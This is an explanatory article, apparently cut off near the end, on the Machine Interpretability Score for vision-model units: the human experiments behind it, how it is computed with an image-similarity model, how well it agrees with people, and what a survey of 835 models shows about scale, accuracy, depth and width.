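# The Machine Interpretability Score: measuring how understandable the units of vision models are, without human participants

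## What did human experiments show about scale before the score existed?

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is an automated estimate of how well a person could understand one small component of an image-recognition network from example images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced the score in 2024 in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and computed it for more than 70 million components of 835 vision models. Until then, researchers had to pay people to take a test on every component they wanted to rate, and the largest such study had covered 767 components in nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that human testing on the scale of their survey would have cost more than a billion US dollars. The score predicts how people would do on one particular test, so its meaning depends on how that test works and what earlier human results had shown.

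### Units and the images that explain them

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide over the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. In this line of research, a unit is either one channel averaged over all image positions or one neuron of a fully connected layer (where every neuron takes in all the values from the layer before). Each unit produces a single number per image, called its activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what networks compute internally, often start from units in the hope that each one represents a recognisable feature, such as a texture or a dog's ear. Per-unit interpretability is how well someone who has seen explanations of a unit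 can predict which new images activate it strongly.

The explanations are images: positive ones activate the unit strongly, and negative ones activate it as weakly as possible. The simplest way to get them is to run a large photo collection through the network and keep the photos that activate the unit most and least. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose main training set holds about 1.28 million labelled photographs. But features in photographs usually appear alongside others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably all show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky.

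Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem. The method, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised in *Feature Visualization* (2017), starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. This produces a synthetic image that ideally contains only what the unit responds to. Without constraints the images are noisy, so researchers add some to make them look more natural. This led critics to ask whether the published images still showed what the units responded to.

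Some units cannot be explained this way because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. A prominent explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this idea in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They also pointed to real cases, including GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a Google image classifier from the mid-2010s in which polysemantic units become more common in later layers.

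### The forced-choice task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) addressed the dispute over feature visualization with a test that had right and wrong answers. In each trial, a participant sees nine negative explanation images on one side of the screen and nine positive ones on the other. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the strongly activating one by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence, and then sees the correct answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

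Participants don't need to know what a neural network is. The experimenters told lay participants that the positive images were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favourite. Participants can answer correctly by spotting what the positive images share, or by recognising the negative pattern in one query image and choosing the other. The second method is a shortcut that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later identified as a flaw in the task (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026).

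Borowski and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as explanations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Without explanation images, participants were close to chance. A second experiment reproduced the gap, with 72% correct for feature visualizations and 91% for photographs. In that experiment, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not, which made it reasonable to move the task from the laboratory to the internet.

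These are best-case numbers because the query images came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. The researchers wanted an upper bound on how helpful the explanations could be. They also said they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how they had done it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit. Feature visualizations raised accuracy only from 60% to 68%, with no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of picture.

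### Two reasons to expect scale to help

By 2023 the best vision models had far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than GoogLeNet, and some had hundreds of times more training images. Zimmermann and colleagues saw two reasons to think this growth might have made units clearer as a side effect.

One reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret is that they may need less superposition. With more units, a network can represent a feature in its own unit instead of packing several into one, and a unit that represents only one feature should be easier to understand. This argument holds only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units, which isn't guaranteed.

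The other reason comes from comparing how models and people behave. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested both on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images. People and models still differed in which images they got right, but in at least some cases the difference was narrowing for models trained on very large datasets. A model that makes decisions more like a person's may also rely on features that a person would recognise. This is a looser inference, since two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and the 2023 paper presents it only as "conceivable".

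### Nine models and 130,000 answers

To test the idea, Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models that differ along four axes.

| What varies | Models |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks of different depth and width (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201); ViT-B, a transformer, against ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network |
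| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million ImageNet images, against CLIP versions of both pre-trained on 400 million samples from the LAION collection |
| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to withstand small changes to an image that are designed to fool it |

The training-data comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the training goal also changes. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, while the standard versions learn to assign labels.

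The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks have more units in their later layers and drawing from all units at once would have favoured those layers. After a pilot with members of their own laboratory, they decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and calculated that detecting it would take about 86 units per model with 30 answers each. They settled on 84 so that the trials divided evenly among 63 participants.

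The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each one did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. The researchers threw out the data of anyone who failed more than one catch trial, rushed, took far too long or nearly always clicked the same position. They kept 76,000 of the 133,310 recorded trials. About 10,570 of the others were rejected only because the worker had already taken part. Everything else builds on the share of correct answers for each unit, which the 2024 paper calls its Human Interpretability Score (HIS).

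With photographs as explanations, all nine models scored around 80%. None scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the set, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers, scored lower. The paper describes a possible "regression" in interpretability, but most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant with photographs, so the lack of improvement is the firmer finding.

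More accurate or more human-like models were not more interpretable either. The nine models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but their interpretability varied much less and showed no dependence on accuracy when the explanations were photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues also ranked the models by how closely their behaviour matched that of people, using the benchmark from Geirhos and colleagues, and again found no benefit to interpretability. These results count directly against the second of their two reasons. They are weaker evidence against the superposition argument, because the study did not measure superposition. Larger models may have stored more features and left their units as crowded as before.

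Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them. The researchers left out the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way of making such images for them. Earlier researchers had tuned the method for GoogLeNet, so it might have suited other models less well. The team therefore adjusted the settings separately for each unit and required every synthetic image to activate its unit at least as strongly as the strongest photograph did. With synthetic images, the robust ResNet-50 was clearly more interpretable than the ordinary one, as earlier work had suggested, but photographs were still far more useful for it. Interpretability with synthetic images also declined as ImageNet accuracy rose.

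Scores varied considerably among units within a model, more than average scores varied between models. In the two CLIP models, unlike most of the others, a unit's score was strongly related to its depth in the network. The paper suggests that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones, which would leave the average about the same.

### What happens when the test gets harder

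A score of 80% measures performance on the easiest possible questions, because the strongly activating query images came from roughly the top 200 of the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. They also used less extreme images for the weakly activating queries. The explanation images stayed the same.

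An image at the 99th percentile activates a unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, although nearly 13,000 training images activate it even more. Even this small step away from the most extreme images sharply reduced people's accuracy when the explanations were photographs. With feature visualizations, people did little better than guessing. Accuracy kept falling at the higher difficulty levels. Units that people found easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy, so a good score on extreme images is weak evidence that someone understands the unit's ordinary behaviour.

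The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else just below, because the explanation images would then show participants the wrong thing. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth hump that tapers off. This is only some reassurance, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder test, and a unit that responds to two unrelated features could also produce a smooth hump. Even if part of the drop comes from a change in what the unit responds to, the practical problem remains, since people who inspect units usually look at the same extreme images.

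### How far the null result reaches

The study tested nine models spanning a thirteenfold range of size and found no benefit from scale in how well people understood individual units, using two kinds of image to explain them. It was designed to detect differences of 10 points or more, so it cannot exclude smaller effects. The researchers could not test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released it. Given the trend, they thought more models were unlikely to change the result much.

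A larger gap in coverage is that the study tested only single units. A network might represent a feature as a pattern across many units, and that pattern could be clear even if every unit looked muddled. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that single units must carry some meaning because people scored well above chance. They granted that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features. The study also did not look at circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out a computation together. Scale could make circuits easier to understand, or show a benefit with a better explanation method, without contradicting any of these results.

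### The price of asking people

The researchers paid workers about $15 an hour, or $2.79 per session, whether or not their answers passed the checks. With the platform's fees, the experiment cost around $12,000 and covered only a small sample of each model's units. GoogLeNet, the smallest model in the study, has about seven thousand units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of them would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, twice the budget of the whole study. Anyone trying to design a more interpretable network would face a similar expense for each new version.

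The authors therefore published their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) and called for an automated measure that agrees with human judgment, which developers could eventually use to train models to be interpretable. The first release, in July 2023, had over 120,000 answers, and the final version has more than 130,000, covering 767 units. Each entry records the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the dataset also includes the query and explanation images.

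The team made two quick attempts to predict the human scores. It guessed that a unit would be easier to understand if its activation was concentrated in one spot of the image, or if the unit was rarely active. Both properties were at most weakly related to how well people did, which suggested that a useful predictor would have to account for what the images look like.

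## How is the score computed, and does it agree with people?

An image-similarity model can take the forced-choice task in a person's place. It compares each query image with the explanation images and picks the query that looks more like the positive ones. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this within months of the first release of IMI. They used LPIPS, an older similarity measure that compares the responses two pictures produce in several layers of an image classifier. For each query, their program found the most similar of the nine positive explanations, then chose the query with the closer match. It did not use the negative explanations.

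The program's choices matched those of the human participants only moderately. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best result was 0.71, for early layers of ResNet-50, and agreement was lower for later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore used an early layer for most of their remaining analysis. They also found that the program often chose correctly on nearly every task for a unit, so the share of correct choices could not distinguish understandable units from very understandable ones.

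The MIS, which Klindt also worked on, addresses both problems. It replaces LPIPS with a newer similarity model closer to human perception. It also gives a probability for each task instead of just a choice, so two units can still receive different scores when the program gets every task right for both.

### From images to a score

For one unit, with photographs as explanations, the computation in the 2024 paper by Zimmermann and colleagues runs as follows:

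1. Run the ImageNet training set through the network. Find the 200 images that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. (Units whose activation hardly changes across the whole set get no score.)
2. In each group of 200, set aside the 180 most extreme images as explanations. The other 20 become query images.
3. Build 20 tasks. Each has nine positive explanations, nine negative ones, one strongly activating query and one weakly activating query. Spread the explanations so that every task gets a similar mix of activation levels.
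4. Measure how similar each query is to each explanation, and average the results separately for the positive and negative sets.
5. Turn these averages into the probability of a correct choice, and average that probability over the 20 tasks.

The same steps work for any direction in activation space (a weighted combination of units) because they require only one number per image.

The similarity model in step 4 is DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023. They took several pre-trained vision networks and fine-tuned them on human judgments of how similar images look. DreamSim uses these networks to turn an image into a long list of numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

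Write q⁺ for the strongly activating query, q⁻ for the weakly activating one, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the positive and negative explanations. Then s(q, E) is the average similarity between a query and the nine images in a set, and step 5 uses these formulas:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ measures how much more the strongly activating query resembles the positive explanations than the negative ones. Δ₋ measures the same difference for the weakly activating query, so it should be negative if the unit is easy to understand. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant α controls how steeply confidence rises with the difference in similarity.

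In an example task with invented values, the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.55 to the positive explanations and 0.25 to the negative ones, so Δ₊ = 0.30. The weakly activating query has average similarities of 0.28 and 0.42, so Δ₋ = −0.14. The difference, Δ₊ − Δ₋, is 0.44.

Adding the two correct pairings (0.55 + 0.42) and subtracting the two wrong ones (0.25 + 0.28) gives the same 0.44. One query can therefore be enough to solve a task. If a unit's weakly activating images share a distinctive look, the score can be high even when its strongly activating images have little in common. People can also solve the task by relying on the weakly activating images alone.

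### A puzzle about α

The paper gives α = 0.16 and multiplies by it in the formula. In the example, that makes p = σ(0.07) = 0.52, barely better than guessing, even though both queries clearly match the right side. No unit could score above about 0.65 with this formula, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4, and σ(0.16 × 4) ≈ 0.65. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues report averages of 0.99 for the highest-scoring units.

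Dividing by 0.16 makes the numbers fit. The example then gives p = σ(2.75) = 0.94, and a difference of about 0.74 is enough for a probability of 0.99. Judging by the reported scores, α is probably a divisor, although the paper does not say so. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the February 2024 preprint by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, has the same formula and value, so the error was not introduced in the final version.

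Computing the score from the printed formula gives values crowded around 0.5 and can also change how the units rank. With division, a task counts for nearly a full point once the difference reaches 1, so a few very easy tasks cannot make up for several failed ones. With multiplication, the curve is almost straight over the possible range, so large differences keep adding to the total.

### What "without humans" means

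Rating a new unit takes no new participants, but the score depends on human judgments in two ways. DreamSim was trained on them, and Zimmermann and colleagues used a random 5% of the units in IMI, about 38 of the 767, to choose α so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones.

The calibration carries only a small risk of making the later comparison with IMI look better than it should. α is the only fitted number, and it is the same for every unit, so it cannot encode which units people found easy. The published correlations include the calibration units, but these are only 5% of the data and can't account for much of the agreement.

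The score uses 20 tasks per unit because the earlier human studies had used up to 20. The researchers also recomputed GoogLeNet's scores with fewer tasks, and the results moved steadily closer to the 20-task score as they added more. This shows how quickly the score stabilizes, but a 20-task score could still differ somewhat from one based on hundreds of tasks.

A unit's MIS depends on the kind of explanation used, so the same unit might score well with photographs and badly with feature visualizations. The preprint suggested that a general score could use the unit's best result across several explanation methods. Nearly all the published results on units and models use photographs, which had worked best for people.

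### Agreement with the human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues first checked whether the MIS could reproduce the human comparison of models. For each model, they averaged the human scores (HIS) and the MIS over the tested units. Across models, the Pearson correlation between the two averages, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.98. The Spearman correlation, which considers only the ranking, was 0.94.

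Averaging over many units cancels most of the errors in individual scores, which makes a high correlation across models easier to reach. IMI also includes some models in more than one setting, such as harder versions of the task, for a total of 14 conditions. If those conditions are among the compared points, part of the high correlation may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones, which is simpler than ranking nine models that all score around 80%. The correlations across models were still strong when the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS or DISTS, two older similarity measures. The comparison of models therefore gives little evidence about which similarity measure is best.

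Single units are a stricter test. Across all units in IMI, the MIS and the human scores had a correlation of 0.80 by both measures. Replacing DreamSim with DISTS lowered the correlation to 0.70, and replacing it with LPIPS lowered it to about 0.5. LPIPS and DISTS use AlexNet and VGG16, two early image classifiers trained on ImageNet, while DreamSim combines newer networks trained on more data. Fine-tuning on human judgments may also help, but the metrics differ in several ways, so this comparison can't separate the effects.

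Grouping the units hides these differences again. When the researchers sorted the units by MIS, divided them into groups and averaged the human scores in each group, the correlation rose to 0.99 for DreamSim. It was 0.95 even for LPIPS, which predicts the scores of individual units poorly. The high correlations between averages are good evidence for using MIS to compare large sets of units, but the per-unit correlation of 0.80 is the relevant figure for judging whether a particular neuron is understandable.

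#### How close 0.80 is to the best possible result

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1 with the human scores, because each score is a noisy estimate based on about 30 answers. If people answer correctly 80% of the time for some unit, their measured accuracy over 30 answers would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

Zimmermann and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that this noise allows. They treated each unit's recorded score as the true chance of a correct answer, simulated 30 right-or-wrong answers with that chance, and computed a new score from them. After 1,000 repetitions, they estimated the ceiling at 0.82, only slightly above the MIS's actual correlation.

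According to the appendix, the last step was to correlate the simulated scores with the MIS. But adding random noise to the human scores should lower their correlation with the MIS below 0.80, so this procedure is unlikely to produce 0.82. The figure is more plausibly the correlation between the simulated scores and the recorded ones. Either way, it is an estimate, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.82 is too small to support a strong conclusion.

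The ceiling shows that IMI leaves little room to measure improvement. A better similarity model might predict people's answers more accurately and still show almost no gain on this dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing future versions of the score may require more human answers.

#### Feature visualizations

The researchers also computed the MIS with feature visualizations as explanations, without changing any settings. Across models, its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.95 and its Spearman correlation was 0.88. This is encouraging because α had been set for photographs, and synthetic images look quite different from the ones people usually compare. However, the evidence is thinner than for photographs because the human study had no feature visualizations for its two transformers, and the result is for per-model averages, which even LPIPS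 predicts well with photographs.

### Predicting the results of a new experiment

All of these comparisons used answers that already existed. Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the scores before collecting any answers. In each of two models, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest among those that people had not yet tested. The high group averaged 0.99 in both models. The low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

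A group of 236 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did the same task as in the 2023 study, with the same attention checks and pay. They did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen units from IMI. These differences were statistically significant. Human accuracy was also close to the predicted values, with a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.81 over the new units.

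This is the best evidence for the score, since neither the researchers nor the similarity model had people's answers for these 168 units. If the MIS had only reflected some peculiarity of IMI, the high and low groups should have been much closer together. The low group is especially useful because random sampling would rarely have turned up so many units that people can barely understand, and the researchers used the score to find them among thousands.

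Choosing units from the two ends of the range makes a correlation as high as 0.85 easier to reach, because a predictor only has to tell very good units from very bad ones. The result doesn't show that the score ranks ordinary units any better than it did on IMI, where the correlation was 0.80. Both models in the experiment are convolutional networks, so it did not test predictions for new units of a vision transformer. The experiment is a test of prediction, although the paper calls it causal. The researchers selected units by score and checked whether people agreed, but changed nothing inside the networks.

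### What it costs to run

A unit's 20 tasks require 720 comparisons between images, but each comparison takes little computation. DreamSim has to process each ImageNet photograph only once, and the program then compares two images by computing the cosine of the angle between their stored lists of numbers. Most of the remaining work is running the dataset once through the network under study to find the extreme images for all its units together.

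Zimmermann and colleagues needed less than one hour on average to score all the units of a model on one graphics card, such as the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018. They estimated that reproducing all the experiments in the paper would take about 1,000 hours on one such card. Using feature visualizations instead of photographs would take more computation, because making each visualization requires hundreds of passes through the network.

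### Later uses beyond vision models

The formula can be applied to inputs other than pictures, because it requires only a set of inputs, an activation for each one and a measure of how similar two inputs are. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) applies the score to vision models, language models and neurons in monkeys.

Zhou and Klindt's paper is mainly a mathematical study of when a trained network will represent each underlying variable of its data in a separate unit. If two systems do this for similar data, a unit that cleanly represents one variable should have a counterpart in the other system. Zhou and Klindt used the MIS as a stand-in for how cleanly a unit represents a variable. They measured how well a unit matched the other system by its largest absolute correlation with any unit there. They predicted that units with a higher MIS would have better matches.

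In four vision models, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, the relationship was positive for all twelve ordered pairs. It was also positive, though weaker, in three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama). For the language models, the inputs were the 100,000 most frequent single words in Wikipedia, and the similarities came from GPT-2's internal representations of those words. Zhou and Klindt say this choice avoids circularity, but GPT-2 was also one of the models they tested, so the result for that model may still be circular.

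The monkey data came from earlier recordings in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Two macaques, Chabo and Tito, had each viewed 3,200 images while researchers recorded 58 neurons in Chabo and 110 in Tito. The correlation between the MIS and the best match in the other monkey was 0.158 for Tito's neurons (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 for Chabo's (p = 0.312). The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this far from zero if there were really none, and neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Both correlations are positive, as predicted, but the data are also compatible with no relationship. Noisy recordings could also produce a positive correlation, since a noisy neuron would tend to have both a low MIS and poor matches.

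Zhou and Klindt report no test with people for any of these systems. Their correlations link the MIS to the matching measure, so they can't show whether a person would understand a high-scoring unit in a language model. For vision models, the earlier checks on IMI give some evidence that the score agrees with people, although Zhou and Klindt changed the set-up to 100 reference items with 10 queries each. For words and for neurons in the brain, no comparable set of human answers supports the score.

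*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, conference poster, May 2026) also uses a similarity model as the participant, but with a different test. It uses an odd-one-out task, in which the solver has to find the item that doesn't belong with the others, to measure how consistent the inputs that most activate a unit look. For images, the similarity model is DreamSim or LPIPS. One intended use is to compare sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

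A second version of the task, which compares images across units, estimates how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. The MIS has no counterpart because it rates each unit alone. A sparse autoencoder with a thousand near-copies of one clear feature would get a high average MIS while describing very little of what the layer represents. As in Zhou and Klindt's work, human judgment enters AutoPsych only through the similarity models. The abstract by Issa and colleagues reports no comparison between the new measures and human answers.

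## What did the survey of 835 models find, and what does it say about scale?

Because the MIS needs no new participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score nearly every unit of 835 image classifiers, more than 70 million units. Ten of the models are the nine from the 2023 study and an additional robust ResNet-50. The other 825 come from timm, an open-source library of pre-trained vision models. They differ in architecture and training data, but all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage.

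The researchers left out the first and last layers of each model, as in the 2023 study. They also skipped units whose activation was nearly constant (varying by less than 10⁻⁸). These units were rare in most models but made up more than 5% of the units in 22 of them.

The researchers estimate that doing the same with people would cost a billion dollars, which is roughly the 2023 study's cost per unit (about $16) multiplied by 70 million units. The same group's earlier estimate for testing all of GoogLeNet works out to less than $4 per unit, which would lower the total to about $250 million.

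### A narrow ranking with a long lower tail

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with the largest differences at the two ends of the ranking. GoogLeNet scored highest, at 0.908. Of the nine models that had been tested with human participants, the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt-B scored lowest, in line with the human results.

The models differed mainly in their worst units and hardly at all in their best. In most models, the top 5% of units scored above roughly 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the scores of all units in 15 models: the five with the widest spread of scores, the five with the narrowest and five in between. In models with a narrow or medium spread, the scores formed a single hump with a tail towards the low end. Models with a wide spread had a second hump just above 0.5, which consisted of units that are almost impossible to understand, according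 to the score.

A group of near-chance units can lower a model's average a lot. Suppose a model's ordinary units average 0.91. If 28% of its units scored 0.52 instead, its average would be 0.80, and it would drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom even though its other units were as clear as before. Someone choosing a model to study may find the share of near-chance units more useful than the average.

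Some near-chance scores may come from the choice of what to count as a unit. The four models with the widest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer, networks built mostly from fully connected layers. Some of these layers mix information between positions in the image, and three of the paper's four example units are in such layers. A unit there may correspond to a place in the image more than to a visual pattern, in which case its top images would have little in common. Colin and colleagues link the tail of uninterpretable units to superposition, but the survey did not measure superposition.

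Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the ranking with less extreme query images, taken from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations, and scores were much lower. GoogLeNet stayed first among the nine models from 2023, but ResNet-50 fell from third to sixth, so a model's exact rank depends on how hard the task is.

### More accurate models scored lower

Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have a lower average MIS. The paper's text gives correlations of −0.5 (Pearson) and −0.55 (Spearman), while the figure gives −0.54 and −0.59. The preprint by Zimmermann and colleagues contains the same mismatch. The relationship is moderate with either pair, and accuracy statistically accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in the models' averages.

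That allows for many exceptions. The paper lists the ten models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS. Here are five of them.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with GroupNorm | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small (a vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 (part convolutional, part transformer) | 88.1% | 0.864 |

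(Two of the other entries appear to be misprints. One is 0.985, well above the highest average in the survey, and the other is 0.39, well below the lowest.)

This ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, with an MIS only 0.007 lower, and EVA-02 small is more than 16 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, with an MIS 0.018 lower. MIS drops steeply only at about 86% accuracy, so below that level a model can be much more accurate than GoogLeNet and nearly as interpretable by this measure.

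### How this compares with the 2023 result

| | 2023 study | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | People | An image-similarity model |
| Coverage | 767 units in nine models | More than 70 million units in 835 models |
| GoogLeNet | No model scored higher | Ranked first |
| Model size and amount of training data | No benefit | No test |
| Accuracy, with photographs as explanations | No relationship | More accurate models score lower |
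| Accuracy, with feature visualizations | More accurate models score lower | No test |
| Depth of the layer | Clear relationship only in the two CLIP models | Later layers tend to score higher |

The two results on accuracy with photographs are compatible. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the 2023 study to detect differences of 10 percentage points between models, and the models in the survey span only about 11. The 2023 study also had only nine models, and with a sample that small, a true correlation of −0.54 would usually fail to reach statistical significance. The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues has the same problem. It found correlations with ImageNet accuracy between −0.48 and −0.60 across six models, but none of the correlations was significant.

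The team had also used the 10-point threshold as its standard for a difference that matters in practice. The survey established a trend that the human study could not detect, but if the threshold applies to the MIS as well, the trend is small, and only models at opposite ends of the ranking differ by a meaningful amount.

### Accuracy is a poor substitute for scale

The paper does not test the MIS against parameter count or dataset size. The closest comparison in the appendix, with input resolution, showed no trend. Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for scale, because a larger model, more training images, a better architecture or a better training recipe can each raise accuracy.

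A cleaner comparison would use the survey's timm versions of the plain ResNet-50. There are at least 18, all with the same architecture and number of parameters but trained differently. If the more accurate versions also had lower scores, size and architecture could not be the cause. The paper doesn't report this comparison or a similar one for any other model family.

Architecture is an obvious confounder of the correlation between accuracy and interpretability. The most accurate models on the trade-off list are transformers or partly transformers, while the most interpretable are older convolutional networks. These groups also differ in their types of layer and in what counts as a unit. Accuracy may make no difference within any one family, and the overall correlation may appear only because newer families are more accurate and also score lower on interpretability.

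Many of the 835 models are also closely related, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Besides the ResNet-50s, the list includes dozens of ConvNeXt variants and many small variations on other designs. Close relatives are likely to have similar accuracy and similar scores, so a few large families could strongly influence the correlation. The paper doesn't adjust for this.

The null results from 2023 therefore remain the most direct evidence on scale. The survey also found that more accurate models tend to score lower, which makes it less likely that progress in vision models brings interpretability as a side effect. But the survey can't show that making a model larger makes its units harder to understand.

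### Layer type

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the survey to compare types of layer. Most networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to keep training stable, as well as convolutional and fully connected (or linear) layers. Units in linear layers scored highest on average, followed by those in convolutional layers and then two kinds of normalization layer, BatchNorm and then LayerNorm. The differences are small but statistically significant.

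The gap between convolutional and BatchNorm layers is odd. In a trained network, BatchNorm multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. When it directly follows a convolutional layer, it therefore either preserves or exactly reverses the ranking of images by activation, and the MIS is the same in both cases. The gap presumably comes from BatchNorm layers in other positions, or from comparing different sets of models, since not every model has both types. This makes layer type a weak guide for designing a more interpretable network.

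### Depth

Within a network, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily and then drop again in the last tenth. The three most common groups of layers (convolutional and linear layers together, BatchNorm, and LayerNorm) all follow this pattern. GroupNorm, another kind of normalization layer, shows no overall trend.

The paper's summary is that deeper layers are more interpretable. To make the trend easier to see, the researchers sorted the layers of each type into 30 groups by relative depth and averaged the scores in each group. Depth correlates with these averages at 0.77 to 0.86 for the three main types of layer. For individual layers the correlations are only 0.33 to 0.45, so depth predicts a particular layer's score fairly weakly.

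The 2023 study found a strong relationship between interpretability and depth only in the two CLIP models, and the researchers tentatively attributed this to the models' very large training datasets. The survey found that interpretability rose with depth when averaged over hundreds of models, many of them trained only on ImageNet, so the rise may not require a very large dataset. But the survey pooled all the models and did not check whether the rise was steeper in those with more training data.

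The human study covered only 84 units per model, so it could easily have missed a modest trend. A score that falls, rises and falls again also produces a weak correlation, even if the pattern is real.

The rise is also surprising because researchers had found that polysemantic units become more common in later layers of GoogLeNet. One possible explanation for the rise is that later units tend to respond to whole objects or large parts of them. A similarity model may then rate a unit's top images as similar, even if the unit also responds less strongly to something else.

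### Width

If more units mean less superposition, wider layers should be easier to interpret. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's width with that of other layers of the same type in the same network. Relatively wide layers had higher interpretability scores.

As with depth, averaging makes the relationship between width and score look stronger. When the layers were averaged in five groups by width, the Pearson correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for BatchNorm. For individual layers, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.06, respectively. In convolutional and linear layers, the low, middle and high scores all rose with width, so the improvement was not limited to the least or most interpretable units.

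The researchers took this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more, could make a model more interpretable. They also warned that other factors, such as depth, might explain the pattern. In many convolutional networks, later layers are wider, and later layers tend to score higher anyway.

Relative width is also a weak test of the superposition argument, which is about whether a network has enough units for its features. Even the widest layer in a network can have too few. Comparing ResNet-50 with Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels in some layers, is a more direct test. Wide ResNet-50 ranked lower on the standard task and higher on the harder one. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but these results don't clearly support the idea that widening a network makes its units easier to understand.

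### How the score changes during training

The survey covered fully trained models. In a separate experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and computed its average MIS after each epoch.

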